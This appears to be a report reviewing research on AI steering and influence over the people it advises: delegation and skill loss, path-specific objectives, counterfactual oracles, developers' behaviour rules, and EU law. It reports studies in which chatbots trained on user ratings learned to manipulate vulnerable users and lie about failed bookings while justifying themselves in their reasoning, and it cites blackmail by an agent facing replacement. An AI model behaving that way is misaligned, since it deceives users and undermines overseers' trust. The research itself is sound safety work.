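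Oberman leaves changes in people's preferences to future work. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests why these changes matter. In two of its experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. If it lasts, a cap on how often people follow the AI's advice would not limit it, because they would be acting on their own preference.

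The model also assumes that people stay as capable as they were at launch. Someone who has let an AI compare suppliers for years may no longer be able to do it well. A reset would then return the decision to someone less skilled than before. Studies of repeated AI use rarely measure this loss of skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that they track whether people rely on the AI appropriately, not whether people can still reason without it.

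*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a person's skill changes when they give a share of their tasks to an AI. They gain skill from the tasks they do themselves and lose it on those they hand over. They hand over more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. The model has two stable outcomes. The person ends up either fully skilled and working alone, or with no skill and handing over everything, even though nobody in the model is trying to make them dependent.

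Small differences at the start can decide which. For a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is a starting share of

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − s + Δs),

where s is the AI's skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and Δ is how fast unused skill decays. With s = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this is one third. Someone who starts by handing over 30% of their tasks eventually returns to working alone, while someone who starts at 40% becomes completely dependent. With s = 0.9, the tipping point falls to about 5%, because a better AI gives people less reason to practise. The dependent person then performs nearly as well as a fully skilled one for as long as the AI works, and has nothing to fall back on if it stops.

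A cap may do more about the loss of skill than Oberman expects. He argues that neither caps nor resets address it, but in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a cap that keeps delegation below the tipping point prevents the dependent outcome. The person practises enough to overtake the AI, notices that they do better alone, and delegates less. Resetting the AI's memory would not have this effect.

How strict the cap would have to be is unclear. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a different model of delegation and lost ability, in which doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of a person's capability. That would allow the AI to handle the other 80%, compared with less than a third, or even less than 5%, in Huang and Vishnoi's examples. They say their model shows what kinds of outcome are possible and is not calibrated to human behaviour.

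## Can an AI be kept from choosing its words for their effect on the decision?

A cap limits how far an AI can push its principal, but the AI may still gain by pushing as far as the cap allows. An anti-steering condition is meant to remove that gain while leaving the principal free to change their mind.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes removing an incentive from forbidding an effect. An AI with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. It also has no incentive to preserve those preferences, so it won't obstruct changes from good arguments or new evidence.

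### Where the motive comes from

An AI can have an incentive to steer people even if nobody intended it. Suppose a developer scores a news recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what its users like, but also by making them easier to predict, for example by turning people with mixed interests into people who click only on sport.

One defence is to train the system only on immediate results, so that it never learns from the later benefits of changing its users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game. In each round, the AI could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. They trained it to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never have given up the half point, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

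The researchers then trained many AIs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the AIs often learned to make the sacrifice, even though each was learning only from the current round. AIs that happened to make the sacrifice tended to score higher later, so they were more likely to be kept.

One learning method sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the AI made the sacrifice 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its previous move, so one sacrifice often followed another, and the bonus from the earlier one made the later one look profitable.

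In a simulated news service, selecting the best recommenders made them more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers tried moving each recommender between separate copies of the simulation so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple game but not in the news service. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most returning users selects in a similar way, even if it trained every version only on immediate results.

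User ratings can create a more direct incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations, but after a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to win approval.

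In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers designed the setting so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users reacted badly when they heard about the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

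Few real users would reward bad advice so reliably. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied that they were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in the 2% and to answer everyone else appropriately. In a service with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people, but an auditor who read 50 random conversations would expect only one to involve such a user.

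Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave this chatbot the same scores as the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* is a later paper on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

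The chatbot's written reasoning didn't reveal the motive either. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice there as good for the user, so an auditor may learn little by asking an AI why it chose its words.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, but all the models were small by today's standards and all the users were simulated. The experiments show that training can reward influence even when nobody sets it as a goal, but they can't show how often commercial training produces such behaviour.

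### Scoring a message as if it changed nothing

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the AI's motive to steer by changing how its score is calculated. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be like and an AI could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. It gives a person's political beliefs as an example. For an AI adviser, the manager's choice of supplier could be another.

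In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) worked out what an AI could have an incentive to control. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. In the supplier example, the AI can have an incentive to control the decision only if arrows lead from its message to the decision and from the decision to the AI's score.

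A *path-specific objective* removes the arrow from the message to the decision when calculating the score. The value of a message m is then

score(m) = E[U(m, D(m₀))],

where E means the average over chance, U is the usual score, m₀ is a baseline message, and D(m₀) is the decision the manager would make after reading the baseline message. An ordinary score would use D(m), the decision the manager makes after reading m itself. The decision is fixed only in this calculation, and the real manager is still free to change their mind.

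Suppose an AI's score is the accuracy of its message plus the probability that the manager chooses A, perhaps because A pays the developer a commission. The figures below are invented.

| | Accuracy | Chance of A | Ordinary score | Score with the decision held at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.90 | 85% | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Message 2 | 0.95 | 60% | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With the ordinary score, the AI sends message 1, giving up some accuracy to sell A. When the decision is held at 60%, the AI earns 0.60 for the sale with either message, so it sends the more accurate one.

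The AI can still send a message that has a large effect. If a third message reports the fire at B's factory with an accuracy of 0.98, and every manager who reads it chooses A, its score is 0.98 + 0.60 = 1.58, and the AI sends it.

In this example, holding the decision at a baseline of 45% or 80% instead would not change which message scores highest, because every score would shift by the same amount. The baseline matters when a message is more useful after one decision than after another. For example, if the AI also earns points for attaching the order form the manager will need, it attaches A's form when the baseline is 60% and B's when it is 45%.

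Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on an AI that had to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path earned 1 point and the short path earned 10, but a person was blocking the short path, and the AI could push them into a river. An ordinary AI pushed the person in. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and calculated the score as if the person were still on the path, the AI took the long path. If the person ended up in the river by accident, it took the short path. The researchers see this flexibility as an advantage, but the AI also has no motive to pull the person out.

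They also used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but letting the recommenders earn loyalty through good service. They tried holding interests at their starting point, letting them develop by a simple rule, and simulating how they would have developed under random recommendations. Each version slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy.

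### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle removes the motive by changing which answers count. Armstrong and O'Rourke write its reward as

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity it has to predict and o is its answer. I is 1 if the system hides the answer from everyone and 0 if people read it. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best average score to an honest estimate. One example is −(F − o)².

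In their simulation of fictional companies, publishing a prediction changes a company's profit to

0.7 × the profit without a prediction + 0.6 × the prediction.

This is how the counterfactual oracle's prediction of 6 raised a profit from 6 to 7.8. An oracle scored on its published answers would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, exactly as predicted. That announcement would raise the profit by 75% instead of 30%.

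The counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its predictions, so the ones it publishes stay wrong however long it trains. This hurts profit forecasts but helps with warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acts on them. If the oracle predicts that B will deliver late, the manager can avoid B. An oracle scored on the answers people read could lose points for that warning.

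The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If a firm hides 1% of the oracle's answers, the oracle learns from 100 of every 10,000 questions, and the manager has to decide those 100 cases without its help. The firm also needs an automatic system to check the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if someone tries the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

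After the system hides an answer, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer. This rule would be hard to enforce in an office where everyone has several AI assistants.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also describes a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. No real answers have to be hidden, but the safeguard depends on how well the AI's model represents a world in which its answer stays unread.

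### Shorter horizons and frozen preferences

Developers can also weaken the AI's motive to steer by limiting how far ahead it looks. In Oberman's model, an AI that gives little weight to later rounds never cultivates reliance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the AI earns 100 points for each one it shows him after that. It comes out ahead only from the third step, so an AI that looks one or two steps ahead has no reason to start.

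Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, so an AI that looks only one step ahead uses it. An AI that looks further ahead avoids clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon would not have prevented the manipulation.

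*Indifference methods* make the AI's score independent of a particular effect. Jessica Taylor, who designed the quantilizer, described a general version in 2016, in which an AI pursues a goal while ignoring its influence through a chosen channel. Farquhar and colleagues treat this and several related proposals as special cases of their own method. In "decoupled approval", for example, the AI's reward comes from feedback on a different answer from the one it gave, so the AI can't improve an answer's rating by using that answer to win the user over.

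Another method scores the AI by a frozen copy of the person's preferences, so the AI gains nothing directly from changing them. But the copy can go out of date. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet, hates it, and wants to stop, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his old preferences.

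### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson, Oberman and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The AI estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed collection of data. A sales brochure would enter the data as "B's brochure claims that B delivers on time", not as a fact about B. The researchers intend this labelling to make the AI treat what people write as evidence without adopting the writers' goals.

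They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because serious harm would require errors that fit together across many answers, and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. They prove that the probability is small under certain assumptions. Much of the argument depends on one of these, that dangerous predictors are rare before training starts. They also specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it, and their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or misuse.

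An AI adviser introduces a further gap, because something has to turn the probabilities into advice. A developer could use the predictor to estimate how many managers would choose A after reading each of twenty accurate comparisons, then send managers the one with the highest estimate. The system as a whole would be steering managers toward A, even though every prediction was honest.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build their predictor into a system that pursues goals. They want any such goals to be in separate code that people can inspect. Their design also withholds an answer if the predictor's estimate of the harm from releasing it is too high. Withholding answers this way mildly breaches a strict anti-steering condition, since it selects outputs by their effects, but people can inspect the criterion.

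### Influence without a motive

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people makes it safe only if its unintended influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *stable* if side effects are unlikely to damage it. In the news simulation, users' interests were not stable, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Accurate recommenders showed them the same topics more often and so changed their interests faster, whether or not the recommenders had an incentive to do so.

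A manager's choice of supplier may not be stable. If twenty comparisons are equally accurate, a path-specific score based on accuracy is the same for all of them, so habits from earlier training could determine which one the AI sends. If it habitually names the larger supplier first, it pushes every manager slightly toward that supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues linked most of AI's advantage over human persuaders to the number of factual claims it made. An AI scored only on how informative it is might make as many claims and shift people's views nearly as much, though this is a guess, because the AI in their experiments was told to persuade.

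The causal diagram could also be wrong. Suppose the AI's score includes the manager's rating of each message. The designers hold the decision at 60% but forget that enthusiasm for A also makes managers rate messages higher. If this adds 0.10 to the score of message 1, its total rises from 1.50 to 1.60, which is higher than the 1.55 for message 2. The AI again has a reason to promote A, through a path the designers left out of the diagram.

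Even with the right diagram, the designers need to know what the manager would have decided after the baseline message. They can estimate this for a single message by comparing groups. When the influence unfolds over several steps, Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the path-specific effect, and developers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Influence is therefore hardest to score in long relationships, where it may matter most.

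### Advice that has to anticipate the reader

Much advice is useful only because it changes a decision. Suppose that after the fire, choosing A would earn the firm £10,000 and choosing B would earn nothing. If an AI's score is the firm's expected profit, calculated with the probability of choosing A fixed at 60%, the score is £6,000 whether or not the AI mentions the fire. The AI therefore has no motive to mislead the manager or to warn them about the fire.

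The designers therefore have to reward qualities of the message itself, such as its accuracy or how well it answers the question. Those qualities depend partly on the reader. A good adviser explains a contract differently to a lawyer and to a new employee, and has to predict what each will misunderstand. If the designers treat both the manager's decision and the manager's understanding as delicate, the AI loses its reason to be clear.

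One possible compromise is to hold the decision fixed but reward the AI for how well the manager understands the options. After reading the message, the manager could answer questions about both suppliers, and the AI could earn points for each correct answer. It would then have a reason to predict how the manager will read a sentence, but no direct reason to favour A. Whoever writes the questions could still bias the result. If they ask about punctuality but not price, the AI will concentrate on punctuality, which favours A.

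### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

Some AI systems are meant to change people. A tutor should change what students believe, and a therapy chatbot may need to change what its users want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidates for an objective that would reward good changes and give the AI no reason to cause bad ones, and they found problems with all of them.

| Preferences used to judge the AI | Main problem |
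|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The AI may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better ones |
| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
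| Those the person has now, ignoring the future | The AI may still use clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which set that is |
| Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice |

Common methods of training language models on human ratings resemble judging the AI by the person's preferences at the end of the interaction. People rate an answer after reading it, so the AI can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

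Carroll and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. The same numbers that describe an AI turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist could describe an AI that talks someone into taking up exercise. At first the person hates being reminded to run, and later they want a reminder every day. Most people would object to the first kind of influence and many would approve of the second, but an objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat both cases in the same way.

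The researchers don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But someone has to make the judgement. Designers who use path-specific objectives make part of it when they decide what is delicate. Rules that forbid only "undue" influence, such as Carey and Everitt's, require a similar judgement.

The principal can't always settle it either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Even an AI with no motive to steer Alice has to disobey one of her instructions.

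## What limits do developers, designers and laws apply now?

Companies that run AI assistants have to decide in advance, without a formula, which kinds of influence on their users are acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Researchers have tested interfaces that help people resist an AI's influence. The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI.

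### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic published it in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*) and uses it in training.

One of its rules is that Claude should not try to foster excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. But if they have said they want to become a better programmer, a finished answer may serve them badly.

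Unlike Oberman's cap on reliance, this rule allows a manager to follow Claude's advice on every contract, as long as the manager would approve of the arrangement after thinking it over. But months of advice may change what the manager approves of. A manager who has come to see comparing suppliers as a waste of time may sincerely endorse a dependence they would have rejected at the start. The rule protects people only if their reflection is reasonably independent of the AI's influence.

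Anthropic wants Claude to avoid manipulative techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. As a rule of thumb, it says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An AI that chose how to compare suppliers A and B in order to earn a commission would probably fail this test. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained might have passed it, because in their written reasoning they nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

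Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it the user's way. This leaves the final decision to the user but doesn't limit how much Claude's objection may influence it.

Claude's principals include users and the businesses that build products on it, which Anthropic calls operators. Operators can restrict what Claude talks about. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answer as a forecast of delays. Claude should follow the instruction and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. A firm that sells one supplier's products might similarly stop its chatbot from discussing another supplier's. Customers could at least find out about the restriction,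 but only by asking about the other supplier's products.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard for how Claude treats the people who oversee it. Claude should not deceive or manipulate them, or undermine their ability to correct or stop it, even if it is confident that they are wrong. It may still disagree openly. A false report to an overseer would clearly break these rules, but it is harder to tell when an AI has selected accurate facts to lead the overseer to a particular conclusion.

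### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). In the October 2025 edition, "root" rules come first, and neither users nor developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. "Guidelines" come last, and the context of a conversation can override them without an explicit instruction.

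OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. The October edition also added a section on people's ties to the wider world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section is meant to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A company selling an AI companion can't switch it off, because it is at root level.

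Other rules concern why the AI says what it says. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user. When it announced an earlier edition of the Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI also wrote about not steering users with an agenda.

If OpenAI earned a commission from supplier A, a model that followed these rules would ignore the commission when comparing A with B. A strict anti-steering condition would forbid searching for the wording most likely to get the manager to choose A, even if the model sincerely judged A to be better for the manager and was working for the manager's benefit.

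OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 18 August 2026. Its notes on that update cover topics including relationships with teenagers and the handling of false premises, but mention no change to the rules on manipulation.

The table sorts the main rules by the two kinds of safeguard.

| Developer | Rule | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Don't foster excessive reliance that the person wouldn't endorse | Partly a dose limit |
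| Anthropic | Don't bypass a person's reasoning | Neither: it restricts the method |
| Anthropic | Respect the user's own decisions | Neither: it protects the right to decide |
| Anthropic | Don't undermine or manipulate overseers | Neither: it restricts the method |
| OpenAI | Don't allow manipulation or the undermining of autonomy | Neither: it restricts the method and use |
| OpenAI | Avoid language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance | Partly a dose limit |
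| OpenAI | Don't optimise for revenue or useless time on the site | Anti-steering condition for those motives |
| OpenAI | Don't steer users with an agenda | Anti-steering condition |

None of these rules sets a number, such as a maximum shift in a decision or a maximum share of advice that a person may follow. Anthropic's reasons for preferring judgement to fixed rules may explain why. It argues that rigid rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. A 10-point cap would fail in this way if it blocked the news of the fire at B's factory. Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, might learn to protect itself first in other conversations.

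However, Anthropic also says that clear rules make violations easier to spot, and that a user is less likely to talk the model out of a rule than out of a judgement. For much the same reason, Oberman wants a cap that the conversation cannot loosen.

### Do written rules change what models do?

Both companies present these documents as goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

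Training on such a document can greatly change how a model behaves. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude's constitution and had Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B write training dilemmas from it, then grade its own answers. In a test where an email agent faces replacement, the rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

Sycophancy changed much less. When users challenged the model's answer, it ended on the correct one in 84.2% of cases before the training and 86.3% after. This is the result closest to giving advice, but even it measures whether the user sways the model rather than the reverse.

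*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson, Haimes and Anthis (2025), tests more directly whether assistants leave people in charge. Language models simulate users' requests and grade the assistants' answers on six tendencies: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. The researchers found low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score can hide the weakness most relevant to steering.

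More capable models were not consistently better at supporting agency. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested, so the ranking is probably out of date. The benchmark also grades only what the assistant writes, so an answer could score well for leaving the decision to the manager and still move 25 managers in 100 from B to A.

### Forethought's draft rules for advice

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes text that a developer could add to a document like the constitution or the Model Spec. Under this text, the AI is an adviser, not a decision-maker. It should ask questions when it lacks context, but give a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough.

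Much of the draft concerns how people frame their decisions. If a user sees only two options, the AI should help them find others. If a decision is unusually important, the AI can ask whether the user should make it so quickly, or alone. The AI may also mention biases, as long as it presents them as ones anyone in that position might have. To stop this from becoming tiresome, the draft includes a test of whether the user would thank the AI for the reframing, now or in hindsight.

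The author wrote four prompts, described an ideal response to each, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

| Who asks the AI | What the author wanted | How current assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| The head of an AI company, whose safety team recommends a pause on inconclusive evidence | Look beyond "pause or continue", check the rumours about rivals, point out biases and improve the process | Fairly badly: they gave detailed strategy and rarely challenged the process |
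| A senator's aide choosing which health bills to prioritise | Answer by the senator's criteria, then separately mention a valuable pandemic bill | A couple mentioned the bill's impact, but only briefly |
| An OpenAI executive about to divide computing power among competing teams | Ask whether a rushed meeting is the right way to decide | They were too opinionated and too absorbed in the details |
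| A product manager who feels like a change | Explore what is behind the feeling, and mention socially valuable work as one option | Acceptably, but with too little exploration |

These verdicts are the impressions of one author, who spent a couple of days on the work and calls the conclusions very tentative. Nobody has tested whether real users make better decisions with the ideal responses, and a busy executive might find some of the responses irritating.

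Under the draft's anti-steering condition, the AI should not push users towards any particular view or decision. It may use its own opinion about what would be good for society to decide what to mention, but it has to be open about doing so. In the health bills example, the AI answers the aide's question, then raises the pandemic bill with the words "One thing I'll flag separately", and doesn't pretend that the bill would be popular with voters.

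This is weaker than requiring the AI to ignore its effect on the decision, because the AI could still shift many decisions by choosing which considerations to mention, even if it labels each one honestly. Whether an AI should ever use its influence for society's benefit is a larger dispute about the principal's authority.

Forethought also wants the AI to speak up more as the stakes rise, whereas a cap on influence based on Oberman's analysis would usually become stricter for an important and irreversible decision. The two are compatible if the AI mostly adds options and suggests consulting other people, but they conflict when it argues for one option. It does so in the executive's case, where the ideal response leans towards more computing power for safety research. When the executive rejects this and asks for help presenting a minimal allocation to the safety team, the AI states its disagreement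 and then helps write an honest explanation.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

Designers can also protect the principal without changing the AI's reasoning or recommendations. One simple method is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance (agreeing with the AI when it was wrong) compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. They mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

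Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would tend to drop those designs. They also take more time and effort to use, and could lead to a worse decision if someone sticks with a poor first answer after the AI offers a better one.

The method has a side benefit for measurement, because it records the person's first judgement, one of the possible baselines for the AI's influence.

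### Saying when to think, not what to choose

An AI can also point out that a decision matters without recommending anything. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). The players also played some games without help.

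Attention signals and action signals both improved play compared with no AI. For expert players, attention signals, which flag a critical position without naming a move, gave over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals, since knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't work out what to do.

After following an action signal, players made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. The researchers think the ready-made answer interrupted players' own thinking, and one participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. Play improved in the moves that followed attention signals.

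For an expert, this looks like a much better trade-off than withholding advice at random, which reduces the benefit in proportion to the advice withheld. The comparison is loose because INSEAD Knowledge reports how well people played, not how often each signal changed their choice. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, since the AI can identify critical moments very accurately.

An AI can also steer people through what it draws their attention to. If it flags every risk in supplier B's contract and none in A's, it will push the manager towards A without recommending anything. An anti-steering condition would have to cover what the AI flags as well as how it words things.

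### Exposing manipulation as it happens

An interface can label an AI's tactics for the reader instead of limiting what the AI writes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such an interface and tested it with 488 people in the United States. Each participant sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments.

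After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might work on them and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 used the same AI in an ordinary chat window.

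On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for topic, the estimated difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Individual results varied widely in both groups, so some people who got the disclosures probably still moved much further than the average.

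Greubel and colleagues found that telling investors about a bank's conflict of interest barely changed how often they followed its chatbot. Smith and colleagues gave people much more specific information while they were reading the advice. That may explain the different results, although Smith and colleagues measured beliefs rather than a choice between funds. They also had no group that received only the opening warning, so it isn't clear how much the later labels added.

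People who saw the disclosures carried on without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6%. They more often disputed its arguments or asked for something more specific. Their intention to act on the advice fell, but by less than their trust in the AI's good intentions.

A company that installed this system today could not expect the same result. Smith and colleagues didn't have to detect the manipulation, because the AI planned its tactic before each reply and the interface read the plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

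It is also unknown how often disclosures would lead people to reject good advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI and suspicion was usually the right response. A real detector would sometimes flag an honest warning, such as the report of the fire at B's factory, and the manager might then ignore it. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after the experiment, and the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more among people who had seen the disclosures.

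Smith and colleagues also worry that a protective interface could encourage people to keep talking to a manipulative AI because they feel safe. Sometimes it might be better to help them leave the conversation.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The rules and interfaces above are voluntary. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, but only if several conditions are all met.

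The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. The company need not have intended the harm. A related provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

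Like a dose limit, the ban therefore compares a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made, but it sets no numerical limit. It also leaves out most of what a dose limit would cover. An honest message that moves a manager by 25 points falls outside the ban because it uses no forbidden technique. If an AI invents a deadline to sell someone a cheap kettle, it uses a forbidden technique, but the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. The ban could apply if the same lie led someone to sign a ruinous loan.

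Small harms spread over many people are harder to address under current law. If an AI searches through accurate comparisons for the one that sells best, and a million customers each lose a few pounds, a regulator might struggle to prove either deception or significant harm. An anti-steering condition would forbid that search regardless of how much the customers lost.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They appear to have announced no fines under the ban by the end of that year. A regulator bringing a case would struggle to show what any one customer would have decided without the AI. Comparing groups of customers could show that a system distorts decisions across many of them, but the company running it usually holds the data and decides who sees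 which message.

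## When do limits on influence protect the principal's authority, and when do they weaken it?

A manager who signs every contract may still have little say over who gets them if an AI steers the choice. Limiting the AI's influence can give the manager more say, but it can also keep the AI from sharing facts the manager needs to decide well.

### Signing everything and controlling nothing

The distinction between formal authority and real authority, or actual control, comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal and a subordinate who both investigate possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A principal who knows picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because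 choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share of decisions equal to

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose a manager properly investigates 20% of contracts, and an AI knows the suppliers well in 90% of cases. The AI then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the contracts, although it can't sign any of them.

The manager isn't necessarily being careless. If the AI's choices are worth 90% as much to the firm as the manager's own best choices, approving them gives the firm about 85% of the best possible value, compared with 20% without them. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority, and a manager with a long queue of AI recommendations is likely to face both.

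Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that they control the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that a person with no real power to override a recommendation may still take the blame for outcomes they could not control.

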